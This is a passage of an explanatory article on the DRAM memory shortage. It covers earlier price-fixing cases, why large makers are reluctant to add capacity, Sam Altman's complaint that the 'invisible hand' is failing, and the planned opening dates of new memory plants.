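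The industry's record gives the buyers some reason for suspicion. In 2005 Samsung and SK Hynix pleaded guilty to fixing DRAM prices and paid fines of $300 million and $185 million, according to the gaming site Outlook Respawn. Micron escaped prosecution by reporting the scheme and cooperating; TechSpot wrongly lists it among the companies that pleaded guilty. Chinese regulators visited the offices of all three companies in 2018 (Kubota, *China launches probe of foreign chip makers*). South Korean prosecutors opened a criminal price-fixing investigation in July 2026 and raided Rambus, Montage and Renesas (Hsiao, 2026, *Korean prosecutors raid Rambus, Montage, and Renesas*). Those companies supply the small chips that link processors to memory, not the DRAM itself.

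The three makers could also build too little capacity without conspiring. Suppose a company with a third of the market is considering a plant that would raise its own output by 30%, and the world's by 10%. If the extra memory lowered the price by 30%, the company would sell 1.3 times as much at 0.7 times the price, so its revenue would fall by 9% even before it paid for the plant. A newcomer with 5% of the market could add the same amount of memory, triple its output and more than double its revenue. The 30% price drop is only an assumption, but the example shows why big producers are reluctant to expand and why newcomers matter. The most likely newcomers are Chinese companies such as CXMT, and the complaint lists American export controls among the barriers to competition, along with the tens of billions of dollars that plants cost.

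### Is the "invisible hand" failing?

Altman has also reportedly complained that the "invisible hand" is failing in the memory market. Adam Smith used the phrase for the way people who pursue their own profit can end up serving others. In Altman's account, memory makers once spent about $20 billion to earn $19 billion. Now each earns around $100 billion a year in free cash, the cash left after paying for plants and equipment, but they still invest cautiously because they fear another bust.

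His description of the bad years is fair, and even slightly understates how bad they were. In its 2023 fiscal year, Micron took in $15.5 billion and spent about $21 billion.

The $100 billion is plausible as a current rate. Counterpoint estimated DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $200 billion. If the three makers still have 91% of it, they average about $60 billion each a quarter, or $240 billion a year. At the 76% margin Micron earned on sales to the big cloud companies, each would make an operating profit of about $180 billion. After a fifth for taxes, about $145 billion would remain, so each could spend $45 billion a year on plants and have $100 billion left. This estimate assumes that the other two earn margins like Micron's, and it ignores differences in the makers' sizes. It also fits the autumn better than the whole year, because contract prices in the first quarter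 were only a little over half those in the third.

The charge that memory makers invest too cautiously is harder to judge. Micron said in December 2025 that it would invest about $20 billion in its 2026 fiscal year, but it made that plan before most of the price rise. South Korea's president, Samsung and SK Hynix have since announced the country's largest chip expansion ever. *Korea's KRW800tn chip bet risks US fab pressure* (Lin, 2026) puts it at 800 trillion won, or more than $500 billion at 1,500 won to the dollar. But plans this large usually take many years, and companies can slow them if prices fall.

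Samsung similarly stopped work on its fifth plant at Pyeongtaek in 2024 and resumed only in November 2025, when the shortage was already under way. Memory makers that guessed wrong have also gone under, including Germany's Qimonda, which filed for insolvency in 2009, and Japan's Elpida, which did so in 2012, both after prices collapsed. The surviving companies have good reason to be cautious when a customer tells them that demand will keep growing.

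Under the "invisible hand" argument, high prices are supposed to ration the existing memory and lead makers to produce more. They have rationed it quickly, if not always fairly. Increasing production is slow, and Altman is right that the makers' profits would pay for much more construction. But a company that wants them to build more can offer to share the risk. Several cloud companies have signed long agreements that limit how far prices can rise, but a maker that fears a bust needs a customer to promise a minimum price or pay for part of the plant in advance. Letters of intent like OpenAI's ordinarily include neither commitment.

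### How long more production takes

More production is the one remedy that could satisfy both Altman and his critics. TechRadar called his solution to the shortage unconvincing, which is a fair judgment for anyone who needs memory soon. The memory makers announced the following dates between November 2025 and early 2026.

| Plant | Planned date |
|---|---|
| SK Hynix, first plant at Yongin | Opens in early 2027 |
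| Micron, first Idaho plant | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| Samsung, fifth plant at Pyeongtaek | Production in 2028 |
| Micron, second Idaho plant | Running by the end of 2028 |
| Micron, New York | Supply in 2030 or later |

Buyers notice a new plant only some time after it opens, because it starts by making a few wafers and adds equipment over the following years. Micron began building its first Idaho plant in late 2023, about three and a half years before its first wafers are due. If another company started from bare ground today and built at the same speed, its first wafers would come in mid-2030.

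TrendForce expects memory prices to start falling in 2028, which is a problem for Altman's remedy because a plant that a maker approves now could open during the next glut. But TechRadar's *Is Sam Altman going to break into my house* raises the possibility that the AI boom will keep memory expensive until 2030, in which case the plant would be badly needed. A maker can't know how long prices will stay high and can't easily undo the decision to build, so waiting for more evidence may be sensible even if the plant would probably be profitable.

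When memory makers delay building factories, other people lose more money than the makers do. Makers that build too little can keep charging schools, gamers and AI companies high prices, while overbuilding loses money for their shareholders but gives everyone else cheap memory, as it did for PC buyers in 2023. Altman's case for more factories is therefore stronger than his objection to memory in people's homes, but new factories can do little to change who gets memory in 2027.
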